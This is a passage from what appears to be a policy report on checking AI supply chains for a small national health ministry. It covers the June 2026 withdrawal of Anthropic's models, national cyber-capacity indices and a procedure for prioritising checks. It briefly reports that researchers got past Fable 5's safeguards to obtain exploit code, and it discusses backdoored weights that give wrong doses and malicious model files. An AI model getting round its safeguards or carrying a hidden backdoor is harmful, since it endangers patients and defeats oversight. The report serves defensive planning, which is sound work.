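Extracting a foreign model mainly harms its developer. Extracting the ministry's own fine-tuned model could do the ministry more harm, because that model may have memorised clinical notes. This risk exists whether the ministry runs the model itself or pays a provider to fine-tune and host it. Allowing only clinic staff to query the model limits who can attempt an extraction, but removing identifying details from the notes before training gives better protection.

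### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed those safeguards and got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

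On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department. It required licences before Anthropic could provide two of its models to any foreign person, including people living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

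The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. The script received its last answer just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. The error message included a recommendation to use an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It said the directive gave no details of the security concern, and later reported that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration held that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

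Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the European Commission began to assess what the order meant for users in the EU. By 22 June the UK and the EU were lobbying for exemptions. Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*, cited reports that Washington would refuse the British request. Brussels also held talks with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

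Accounts differ on whether the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, ever had access to Anthropic's Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June and that the EU lost it days later. But an ENISA source told Agence Europe after the offer that access was not yet confirmed, so ENISA probably lost only a promise of access.

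Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, all of them American according to Chatham House. It reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reported, and kept the restrictions on Fable 5.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.
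- On 1 July Fable 5 became available again worldwide. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners.
- On 10 September a Commission spokesperson said that ENISA now had access to Mythos 5, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. When the filter blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. A customer who had tested Fable 5 in early June would have needed to test it again in July.

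A ministry that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to it for almost three weeks. The disruption would have been small if its system could switch to another model automatically, since Anthropic's older models stayed available. A broader order could remove all of a provider's models, or those of every provider in one country, and a fallback from the same company would not protect against one.

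### Choosing between an API and a self-hosted model

The ministry could avoid the API by running an open-weight model for every question. That would exchange some of these risks for others:

| Risk | Model API | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A router reads or changes traffic | Possible with an outside router; a direct connection to the provider avoids it | No outside router, but the cloud company controls the machine |
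| The customer receives a different model | Hard to detect through a router; the provider can also change the model | A hash shows whether the file has changed, but not whether it was safe at the start |
| Customer data leaks | The provider, and perhaps a router, may store questions | Questions stay on the ministry's server, which its own staff must secure |
| Outsiders extract a model or its data | The provider can monitor and limit queries, but holds any data the ministry sends for fine-tuning | The base weights are already public; anyone who steals the fine-tuned weights can query them without limit |
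| Access ends | The provider or its government can cut it off within hours | The downloaded copy keeps working, but the cloud service or future updates may stop |

Self-hosting gives the ministry more control but also more work, and makes it responsible for threats that a provider would otherwise handle, including backdoored weights, malicious model files and compromised libraries. A provider may handle these threats better than a ministry with two engineers, although the ministry would largely have to trust the provider to do so.

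The strongest open-weight models are also too large for many governments to run. Woodward and Rogoyski say Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at four bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so a ministry would need at least 18 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each just to hold them. The ministry could pay another company to host the model, but it would then be sending its questions out of the country again, and most of the API risks would return.

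RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* predicts that restrictions like the June directive will push more countries towards open-weight models. If a ministry's local model already answers most questions, a cheaper precaution is to use it as the fallback when the API fails. It will probably answer the hardest questions less well than the API, so the ministry should test it on these in advance and decide which ones should go to a doctor instead.

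## What surveys and indices show about national capacity

Whether a ministry pays for an API or runs its own model, someone has to check the system's components. In a state with limited capacity, that job may fall to the national cyber team. The two best-known international comparisons are a poor guide to whether the team could do it, because they record a country's laws, institutions and programmes but don't test whether its staff could find a fault in an AI system.

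### The Global Cybersecurity Index

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has scored countries' commitment to cybersecurity since 2015. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) is the fifth edition and covers 194 countries. ITU awards up to 20 points in each of five areas: legal measures, technical measures, organisation, capacity development and cooperation. Governments answer 83 questions with "yes", "partial" or "no" and supply evidence, such as a document or a web link, which ITU's staff then check. About 140 experts recommended how much each question should count. In simplified form, the score for one area is

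score = 20 × Σ wᵢqᵢ

where qᵢ runs from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes", and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. A country's total is the sum of its five scores, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A country with no technical measures at all, not even a national CSIRT, could still score 80 out of 100.

In 172 countries, the government named an official to handle the answers. Where a country sent no answers, ITU researched public sources, asked the government to comment, and used its own findings if nobody replied. The officials who answer may not know everything their government has done. ITU found that many countries had joined, or were joining, international agreements their officials didn't know about.

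The average score was 65.7, and ITU reports average growth of 27% since 2020. ITU groups countries into five tiers. The right-hand column below shows the small island developing states in each tier, based on the UN's list.

| Tier | Score | All countries | Small island developing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95–100 | 46 | 2 |
| 2 | 85–95 | 29 | 0 |
| 3 | 55–85 | 49 | 7 |
| 4 | 20–55 | 56 | 20 |
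| 5 | 0–20 | 14 | 7 |

Three quarters of the island states are in the two lowest tiers, compared with 36% of all countries. Singapore and Mauritius are the only island states in the top tier.

Working national CSIRTs are also less common in poorer countries. In 2024, 46% of low-income countries had one, compared with 67% of lower-middle-income, 70% of upper-middle-income and 89% of high-income countries. The poorest countries are improving, however. According to ITU, the average least developed country has reached the level that many other developing countries had in 2021.

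ITU warns that the index records whether a measure exists, not how good it is. For example, Bangladesh and Tanzania are in the top tier, while New Zealand and Latvia are in the third. This is evidence that Bangladesh and Tanzania have more of the measures on ITU's list, but not that their teams would handle an attack better.

The results are also getting old. ITU collected the data in 2023 and 2024, before most of the attacks on AI components described in earlier sections. ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) schedules the next data collection for August to December 2026 and tentatively sets the report for late 2027.

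### Oxford's maturity model

The University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) has a more detailed model, the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM). Its five dimensions are policy and strategy, culture and society, knowledge and skills, law and regulation, and standards and technologies. The model has 23 factors and, by GCSCC's count, almost 800 indicators. GCSCC's *Assessing National Cybersecurity Capacity* lists five stages of maturity: start-up, formative, established, strategic and dynamic.

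The evidence in CMM reviews comes mainly from workshops with government officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) explains that reviewers base the scores on how far the participants agree. Albayaydh and Flechais have both worked on CMM reviews.

Cybil Portal's *Portal of Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model (CMM) Review Reports* (2024) counts more than 120 reviews in over 85 nations. Reviews take place at different times, so the CMM has no single set of current results for low-income or island states. Published reports include Samoa's from 2018 and the Gambia's from 2019. A government can use such a report to plan improvements, but outsiders can't rely on it to describe the national cyber team today.

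Albayaydh and Flechais summarise several other criticisms. Hurel argues that both the CMM and ITU's index risk favouring a narrow, technical idea of a capable state, shaped largely by donors and richer countries. A study of Peru's incident response team found that standard maturity frameworks needed substantial changes to suit a team with few resources. Case studies from Uganda found that progress at the national level had outpaced practice.

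### From the ministry to the household

In their own criticism, published in September 2026, Albayaydh and Flechais focus on the gap between national institutions and the people they are meant to protect. A country can advance on the CMM's legal dimension by passing a data protection law, even if few people know about it or can use it. It can also score well on public awareness by running a campaign, regardless of how many people the campaign reaches.

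The researchers reread earlier field studies of smart homes in Jordan, some of them their own, and compared the findings with the CMM's five dimensions. They then looked for similar problems in independent studies from other countries. They describe four ways in which national capacity can fail to reach a household:

- People may not know their rights. Family members and visitors in Jordan were often unaware that devices were recording them, and had no accessible way to complain.
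- One person may control the device. Whoever buys and sets up a camera decides how it works, while children and domestic workers have little say. A Chinese study that interviewed 26 migrant domestic workers and five employment agency staff found that the country's data protection law had reinforced this imbalance.
- A right may be hard to enforce against a company. Studies of platform workers in several countries found that they had little practical means of challenging decisions made by an algorithm.
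- People may be unable to afford or operate the technology. According to GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, 38% of the world's population live within reach of mobile broadband but don't use it.

The study reviews existing research and collected no new data from households. It also concerns privacy at home, so it is only indirect evidence about AI supply chains. But a health service could easily have the same problem. A country might earn a good score for its national CSIRT even though a nurse who notices a strange drug dose in the assistant's answer does not know whom to report it to.

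### Whether the indices cover AI

Neither comparison covers AI as a separate subject. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index* lists 20 indicators in the method document for its fifth edition, and none is about AI. The closest ones cover the adoption of cybersecurity standards and the training of professionals. A country could earn full marks on both without employing anyone who has worked with AI models.

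None of the CMM's five dimensions is about AI either, and GCSCC has developed a separate tool for that. GCSCC's *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (31 March 2026) is meant for countries at every stage of readiness. Cybil Portal's *National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* describes the pilot version as a one-day workshop where officials, regulators, companies, academics and civil society groups discuss each question. GCSCC held the tool's second trial in Cyprus as part of a research programme with UK funding, according to its *Advancing AI Cybersecurity Readiness*. In November 2025, GCSCC used a prototype at a workshop in South Africa.

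A day of discussion could usefully reveal that no agency is responsible for checking AI systems. Discussion alone would not show whether the national team can find a hidden instruction in a chat template, because that requires testing the team with an altered template.

Broader indices of AI readiness also give inconsistent results. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven such indices that found average correlations of only 33% to 47%, so a government that looks ready on one index may look unprepared on another.

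### Six parts of capacity

ITU writes that many of the 105 countries in its third and fourth tiers are short of staff, equipment and lasting funding. This is close to the definition of a limited-capacity state, but ITU does not quantify the shortages. For a team assessing AI components, capacity has at least six parts, and published figures usually measure them only indirectly.

| Part of capacity | What an AI assessment might need | Closest published measure |
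|---|---|---|
| Staff | Someone with time to follow up an alarm | Headcounts of some teams; estimates of a country's whole workforce |
| Specialist skill | Someone who can read a model's code and run a scanner | Number of countries that report training programmes |
| Computing power | One GPU for a model with 8 billion weights | Data-centre capacity by continent |
| Money | Salaries, equipment and test accounts | Budgets of some teams |
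| Legal authority | The right to see a ministry's files and contracts | Laws in force |
| Access to suppliers | An official API account and a contact who answers | Membership of restricted programmes and partnerships |

### Staff and money

National cyber teams vary widely in size. In July 2021, two months after a ransomware attack disabled much of the country's public health service, the Irish government announced that its National Cyber Security Centre would grow from 25 staff to 45 within 18 months and to at least 70 within five years. The centre's budget that year was €5.1 million. In 2016, New Zealand's government set aside NZ$22.2 million over four years to create its national team, CERT NZ. The much larger US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency began 2025 with about 3,400 staff and an annual budget of about $3 billion, then lost roughly a third of its staff during the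 year.

These bodies do different work, so their figures shouldn't be read as a ranking. The American agency, for example, also protects federal networks and advises on physical security. Ireland and New Zealand are wealthy countries, and a poorer state may have to manage with much less. How much less can only be inferred, because none of ITU's indicators covers a national team's budget or headcount.

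Estimates of national workforces are easier to find but less relevant. In *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, Gorsky (2026) puts the number of people working in cybersecurity at 8,352 in Nigeria, 57,269 in South Africa and 482,985 in the United States, citing 2023 figures from ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals. The US figure appears to be a mistake, because ISC2's 2023 study gave about 483,000 as the *shortage* of US professionals and put the US workforce at about 1.3 million. If Gorsky's figures all came from the same list, the two African ones could also be shortages.

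Even a correct workforce figure would cover a country's whole profession, including people who work for banks and telephone companies, so it would not show how many work for the national cyber team. It can indicate how hard it will be for the team to recruit. Citing the same ISC2 study, ITU reports that the world's cybersecurity workforce grew by 8.7% between 2022 and 2023, while the shortage grew by 12.6%.

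### Skill and free tools

ITU counted 123 countries with training programmes for cybersecurity professionals. It does not report how many people completed them or whether any covered machine learning. Gorsky reports that only about 11% of African graduates have had any formal digital training. Both figures make a shortage of AI security specialists in national teams seem likely, but neither measures it.

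A team that cannot afford commercial products may turn to free ones. In *The Use of Public Data and Free Tools*, Mohd Kassim, Li and Arief (2023) examined how national CSIRTs use them. In August 2021 they searched the websites of 100 national CSIRTs and 11 organisations that connect such teams. In November 2022 they searched the research literature and found 23 relevant papers and one technical report.

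One study found that most of the published discussion was incomplete or fragmented, with little about whether staff thought the tools were useful. It also found official GitHub accounts for 12 of the 100 national teams. The other 88 may still have programmers, since a team can write software without publishing it.

The review left out 25 websites that weren't in English, so it may have missed teams in many of the countries where free tools matter most. Its searches also ended before the model scanners described in earlier sections existed. It produced a list of free tools for incident response, which a small team could use to investigate a stolen password or an infected server. No one has measured whether small teams can also use the model scanners.

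### Computing power

Africa has 18% of the world's population but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to Gorsky. Electricity is another obstacle. In Nigeria, only a quarter of the installed generating capacity is available.

These shortages make it difficult to train a large model or run one for a whole country, but they are less of an obstacle to checking one. An engineer can read a chat template on a laptop, and Microsoft's backdoor scanner should need only one GPU for a model with 8 billion weights. A team in a country with almost no data centres might own one even if a team in a richer country does not. ITU has no indicator for whether teams have this equipment, so a figure for a whole continent is weak evidence about any particular team.

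### Legal authority and access to suppliers

The ITU counted 151 countries with data protection rules in force and 104 with rules for critical infrastructure. Some of these rules are vague about how quickly an organisation must report a breach or what the responsible authority may do. Albayaydh and Flechais cite several reviews that found that data protection authorities in low- and middle-income countries lack staff, money and independence. One Kenyan study, based on a survey of 500 people and 20 interviews, found that nobody enforced the country's data protection rules.

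This is fairly good evidence that privacy law is weakly enforced, but it is less informative about national cyber teams, which may have different powers. To inspect a ministry's AI assistant, a team may need the right to obtain the model file from a contractor, and we cannot tell how many teams have that right from the number of countries with a data protection law.

Access to suppliers is also unequal. Gorsky points out that no African government, company or university was among the early participants in Anthropic's restricted programme for its Mythos model. The paper, from June 2026, argues for partnerships with AI companies, but the list of participants is still evidence of unequal access. Even allies of the supplier's government may wait a long time for access, as the EU's cybersecurity agency did for Mythos. Fewer than half of all countries told ITU that they had a cybersecurity partnership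 with private companies. That figure covers companies of every kind, so probably far fewer countries have a useful contact at an AI developer.

### The growing number of vulnerabilities

Teams have to fit any work on AI around their existing duties, which are growing quickly. By mid-November 2026, the year's count of software vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, according to the French technology site Clubic (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which has made flaws easier to find.

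That is about 313 new vulnerabilities a day. An analyst who spent five minutes on each would need 26 hours to read a single day's entries. Reading every entry, without fixing anything, would occupy between four and five full-time analysts, or nearly a fifth of a team the size of Ireland's in 2021.

No team needs to read the entry for every recorded vulnerability. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them, which would be four or five a day, and many of those will be in software the country's public services don't use. But it is hard to know which ones matter, especially for a team that has no list of what each ministry has installed.

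The total is best read as a sign of how little time a small team may have left for AI systems. It covers flaws in all kinds of software, so it doesn't measure the danger to AI systems specifically.

Cybercrime adds to the workload of cyber teams in some countries. Gorsky reports that incidents involving deepfakes (faked images, video or voices) rose by more than 260% in a year in South Africa, and that deepfakes make up nearly a tenth of fraud attempts in Kenya. These figures cover criminals' use of AI to deceive people and banks, not tampering with models or software libraries, but the same few specialists may have to deal with both.

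### Foreign funding since 2025

Many poorer countries rely on donors for training, equipment and reviews of their capacity. Albayaydh and Flechais write that maturity scores now influence hundreds of millions of dollars of donor-funded work. Several of the largest donors have since reduced their aid.

In January 2025 the United States froze most foreign assistance, and by July it had closed USAID, which had paid for cybersecurity projects in Ukraine and elsewhere. In February 2025 the United Kingdom announced that it would cut its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. In January 2026 the United States said it would leave the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps coordinate this kind of support and is one of GCSCC's partners for CMM reviews.

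The cuts to aid budgets have been measured, but their effect on national cyber teams is only inferred. A donor can protect its cyber projects while cutting other programmes, or move them to a different ministry, and other donors may fill part of the gap. A team whose training or software licences depend on a foreign grant should find out when the grant ends before it takes on regular checks of AI systems.

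## How a small national team can assess an AI system

A team with few specialists can't check every part of an AI system, so it has to decide what to check first. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies published the most complete official advice on AI supply chains in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. They set out risks and protections for each component, but leave organisations to decide what to check first and tell them to choose protections based on their own risk assessment.

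### The agencies' questions

The guidance contains ten key questions, which an organisation can ask of its own staff or of a supplier. In shortened form they are:

| Component | Questions | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where does the data come from, and is it accurate and unbiased? Has anyone tampered with it? How much harm would a leak from the model do? | Trusted sources; hashes; quarantine and testing before use; removal of personal details |
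| Models | Is the saved file safe to load? Has anyone modified the model? Does it contain hidden malware? How well does it handle unusual inputs? | Formats that cannot run code; a register of approved versions; repeated tests; monitoring of inputs and outputs |
| Software | Do libraries and other dependencies add weaknesses? | Hashes and signatures; malware scans; a software inventory; least privilege; security updates |
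| Infrastructure and hardware | How exposed are the machines, drivers and firmware? | Signed drivers and firmware; separate management networks; logs |
| Third-party services | Could a supplier's poor security harm the customer? | Vetting of suppliers; contract terms on audits, data location, use of data for training, and continuity |

This is expert advice, and the agencies give no figures for how much each protection reduces the risk. A small ministry also lacks the means for some of the protections. One is to train several models on different data and compare their answers, which the agencies accept may be impractical for lower-risk systems. Another is to prune or fine-tune a model to disrupt anything hidden in it. Fine-tuning may not be enough, since Zhan and colleagues showed that an attacker can design a backdoor to survive it. Contract terms take few analyst hours, but the ministry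 has to ask for them before it signs.

### Attack codes and evidence ratings

Most of the questions about data and models have codes from NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). NISTAML.023, for example, is backdoor poisoning, and NISTAML.051 is the supply of a maliciously altered model. A team can use the code to look up how an attack works and which defences researchers have tried. The question about data quality has no code because poor data is usually an accident. The questions about software, infrastructure and outside services have no codes either, so a team that worked only from the codes would have missed both attacks on LiteLLM.

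The guidance as a whole refers to an entry called AI Supply Chain Compromise in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The July 2026 edition of MITRE ATLAS (2026) divides this entry into six kinds of attack and rates the evidence for each. Attacks through hardware have the lowest rating, "Feasible", which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as having worked in a research or academic setting. Attacks through container registries, which store packaged programs, have the next rating, "Demonstrated". Attacks through software, data, models and the tools that AI agents use have the highest, "Realized", which means that real attackers have used them.

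The ratings in MITRE ATLAS help a team separate laboratory results from known attacks, but they don't show how often an attack happens. They can also be too broad. For example, the entry for models covers both malware in a model file and attacks on the model's behaviour, so its "Realized" rating is not evidence that anyone has used a backdoor in the weights against a real victim. Users can filter attacks by rating, and Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

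*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy as each covering the supply chain only partly. Its table gives Cisco's own framework full marks on all seven criteria, so it is weak evidence for a comparison. Still, ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy deal with attacks, and a ministry can also lose a model because a government orders the supplier to withdraw it.

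Neither catalogue is a method for setting priorities. Vassilev and colleagues write that their taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should make decisions about AI systems given the attacks it describes.

### A procedure in seven steps

A small team could turn the guidance into the following procedure:

1. Rank the country's public AI systems by the harm that their failure would cause.
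2. List the components of the system at the top.
3. Draw who can change each component.
4. Write out the attack paths, each running from an attacker's access to a harm.
5. Choose the checks that remove the most risk in the hours available.
6. Record what remains unknown.
7. Set the events that will require a new assessment.

The first step is to rank the systems by how much harm a failure could do, which takes no technical skill. For each system, the team asks how many people rely on it, what the worst plausible error would do to them, whether anyone could undo the damage, and what staff would use if the system stopped. An assistant that advises on drug doses would rank well above one that answers questions about museum opening hours, even if the museum's had far more users. Ranking also keeps the team from spending its time on whichever ministry asks first.

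In the third step, the drawing should show every place where the model or its data is stored and the names of the accounts that can write to it, as well as the companies involved. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, points out that different teams usually train, fine-tune and deploy a model, and that they store it in separate places between stages. Anyone who can write to one of those places may be able to change the weights.

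### What an AI bill of materials can and cannot tell a team

An AI bill of materials can supply much of the information needed for the second step. The eight agencies advise organisations to require one, together with a software bill of materials (SBOM). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines an SBOM as a nested inventory of the elements of software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what the record for an AI system should add to an SBOM. Its 50 entries fall into seven groups: the record itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, describes the list as what users can reasonably expect from suppliers.

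For the health ministry, the most useful entries are the hash of each model file, the model it was derived from, the datasets and how sensitive they are, and the outside APIs that receive data. If whoever writes the record can't compute a model's hash, the G7 group wants the entry to read "unknown". That is better than a blank, which could mean that nobody looked.

The record is most valuable when an alert arrives, because the government can search it for every system that uses the affected model or library. But the G7 group warns that such a record doesn't secure a supply chain unless its users connect it to vulnerability scanners and security alerts.

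Records for public models are often incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used a free tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool scores completeness out of 100, awarding points for the share of fields present in each of five categories and deducting points if important fields are missing. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

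| Information in the record | Share of the 97,940 records |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Nearly every record had text in the description field, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholders. Some of the gaps may be due to the tool, which found no statement of intended use in any record. That is hard to believe of so many models and suggests that the tool failed to recognise such statements.

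A complete record would still only list what someone has declared. It wouldn't reveal a backdoor, and a dishonest publisher could fill in every field. Many of the 269 top-scoring records in Erfan and colleagues' study belonged to GGUF copies of well-known models, and all five malicious models in Malspark's scan were also in GGUF format. The ministry should ask for a record and then check the entries it relies on most, starting with the hash.

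### The ministry's attack paths

 From the ministry's component list, the national team can write six attack paths and match each one with a check:

| Attack path | Check |
|---|---|
| A thief with the developer's hub token replaces the model with a file that runs code and copies the clinical notes | File format and hash |
| A malicious version of a library steals the server's credentials and, with them, the notes | Dependencies |
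| An intruder with a leaked cloud key reads the notes or replaces the fine-tuned weights | Cloud permissions |
| Fine-tuning, tampering or a supplier's update changes the assistant's answers, and nobody notices | Behaviour tests |
| The provider or its government cuts off the foreign model | Drill for loss of the API |
| A backdoor in the base model produces wrong doses when its trigger appears | Backdoor scan |

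The checks take 4, 16, 24, 40, 16 and 60 analyst hours, in that order. That is 160 hours in total, and the team has 100. These hours are illustrative. In the four-hour check, an analyst looks at the file's format, compares its hash with one from a separate trusted source, and compares its chat template with the developer's. The 40 hours would allow 400 questions about doses, with six minutes each to get a pharmacist's answer and compare it with the assistant's. If the assistant passed all 400, its failure rate on similar questions would be below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence.

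None of the six checks would detect an API router that reads or changes the ministry's questions. If the ministry keeps the router, the team has to record that risk as unknown.

### Choosing checks for 100 hours

The team can compare the checks by the risk that each one removes per hour:

priority = (yearly chance of compromise × loss × share of that risk the check removes) ÷ analyst hours

To compare losses, the team scores them on a common scale. In this example, an interruption to the foreign model counts as 100 points, the theft of all the clinical notes as 1,000, and a deliberate campaign of wrong doses as 4,000. The ministry, not the analysts, should decide how much worse a wrong dose is than a stolen record. All the chances, losses and shares below are invented to show the method.

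| Check | Hours | Yearly chance | Loss | Share removed | Risk removed | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File format and hash | 4 | 2% | 1,000 | 80% | 16 | 4.00 |
| Dependencies | 16 | 6% | 1,000 | 60% | 36 | 2.25 |
| Cloud permissions | 24 | 6% | 1,000 | 50% | 30 | 1.25 |
| Drill for loss of the API | 16 | 20% | 100 | 80% | 16 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour tests | 40 | 8% | 1,000 | 40% | 32 | 0.80 |
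| Backdoor scan | 60 | 0.5% | 4,000 | 30% | 6 | 0.10 |

The first five checks take 100 hours and remove 130 of the 260 points of yearly risk in the table, so the team would do those five and leave out the scan. The scan's share is low because a detector may find one kind of backdoor and miss others. The shares for all the checks hold only if the ministry fixes what the team finds.

The formula treats the six risks as separate, although some overlap. Narrow cloud permissions, for instance, also limit what a thief can do with credentials stolen through a malicious library. If two independent checks each remove half of the same risk, together they remove three quarters of it. A team that adds up the shares each check removes will overstate how much it has reduced the risk.

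### Which assumption would change the choice

To fit the scan into 100 hours, the team would have to drop at least 60 hours of other work. The least costly way is to give up the cloud permissions and the behaviour tests, which together remove 62 points of risk. The scan removes 1,200 points multiplied by the chance of a backdoor (4,000 × 30%), so it is worth including only if that chance is above

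62 / 1,200 ≈ 5.2%

This is about ten times the 0.5% in the table. A confirmed break-in at the model's publisher could justify such an increase. If the team then put the chance at 10%, the scan would remove 120 points, and the best plan would be the scan, the file check, the dependency check and the drill, which together take 96 hours. Switching to a version from before the break-in might take even less time.

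A faster scan would make less difference. Even if it took only 30 hours, it would replace the behaviour tests, which remove 32 points, to gain 6 points. If the team lost 40 of its own hours, it would drop the behaviour tests first.

Priority scores are a shortcut and may not give the best plan, because a long check can take up the time needed for several short ones. Six checks allow only 64 possible plans, so a team can use a spreadsheet to add up the hours and the risk removed for each.

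### Low and high estimates

A fair objection to all this is that a priority of 2.25 looks like a measurement when it is a product of guesses. Nobody knows the yearly chance that a small ministry's model has a backdoor, and ATLAS's ratings can't supply it. The team can find out whether its ignorance matters by repeating the calculation with low and high values. Suppose that the risk removed by each of the five cheaper checks could be half or double the figure in the table, and that the scan's could be a tenth or ten times as much:

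| Assumptions | Risk removed by the five cheaper checks | Risk removed by the best plan that includes the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Figures in the table | 130 | 74 |
| Everything low | 65 | 34.6 |
| Everything high | 260 | 196 |
| Scan high, the rest as in the table | 130 | 128 |
| Scan high, the rest low | 65 | 94 |

The checks stay in the same order, with the scan last, when all the values are low or all are high. The fourth row is nearly a tie, and in the fifth the best plan includes the scan. Each of the six values can be low or high, which gives 64 combinations. The five cheaper checks are the best plan in 49 of them, and the scan's value is high in all of the other 15.

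So the team needs to judge whether it has any particular reason to suspect this model, because the scan's place in the plan depends on that guess. It doesn't need an exact figure for every risk. It should report the plan and that assumption to the ministry, and keep the scores in its working notes. If two plans score almost the same, the team can choose on other grounds, such as its staff's skills.

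### Attacks that the chosen checks would miss

A more serious objection is that the plan leaves out the gravest attack on the list. A backdoor that made the model give wrong doses could kill patients, and the five cheaper checks would probably not find it. The scan might miss it too, so the ministry needs protection that works even if the model has a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing the application so that an attacker who controls the model's output can do less harm.

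For the ministry, that means limiting what the assistant may do. It should be able to answer questions but not write prescriptions or change patient records. Its server should contact only approved addresses. Staff should take doses from the ministry's approved dose table, which the assistant can help them search, and a pharmacist should confirm any dose the table doesn't cover.

These limits also change the calculation. Suppose that pharmacists checked every dose and caught nine in ten of the bad ones. The loss from a backdoor would fall from 4,000 points to 400, and the loss from unnoticed wrong answers from 1,000 to 100. The scan would then be worth running only if the chance of a backdoor were above about 28%. But catching nine in ten may be optimistic. Vassilev and colleagues cite research suggesting that software engineers who rely too much on AI coding assistants may write less secure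 code, and clinic staff could also become less careful if the assistant is nearly always right.

The clinics also need a way to work without the assistant. A printed dose table and the telephone number of a duty pharmacist would be enough for many questions. The team can test this in the same 16-hour drill by turning off the foreign model first and then the whole assistant. A clinic that can manage for a day without the assistant can also turn it off when someone suspects a problem, without waiting for proof.

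### When to assess the system again

MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of defences, describes attackers who publish a harmless component, wait for people to adopt it, and then release a malicious update. The method works because users tend to examine a component most closely when they first choose it. One assessment at the start is therefore not enough, but the team can't spend 100 hours on every update. It can decide in advance which checks each event requires:

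| Event | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, chat template or round of fine-tuning | File format and hash; behaviour tests |
| New or updated library | Dependencies, for the packages that changed |
| New permission, such as access to patient records | Cloud permissions, and the ranking of the system by harm |
| Notice that the API provider has changed its model or filters | Behaviour tests on the hardest questions |
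| Break-in at the model's publisher | File format and hash; a new decision about the backdoor scan |
| New owner or new contract for any supplier | The drawing of who can change each component |

The ministry will notice most of these events only if it assigns someone to watch for them. Changes to a model behind an API are the hardest to notice, because the ministry has no file to compare. It could ask that model the same 20 questions every month and look for differences in the answers, though such a short test could miss a small change.

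### A sample finding

The team's report should be short enough for a senior official to read and exact enough for an engineer to act on. The results in this example are invented:

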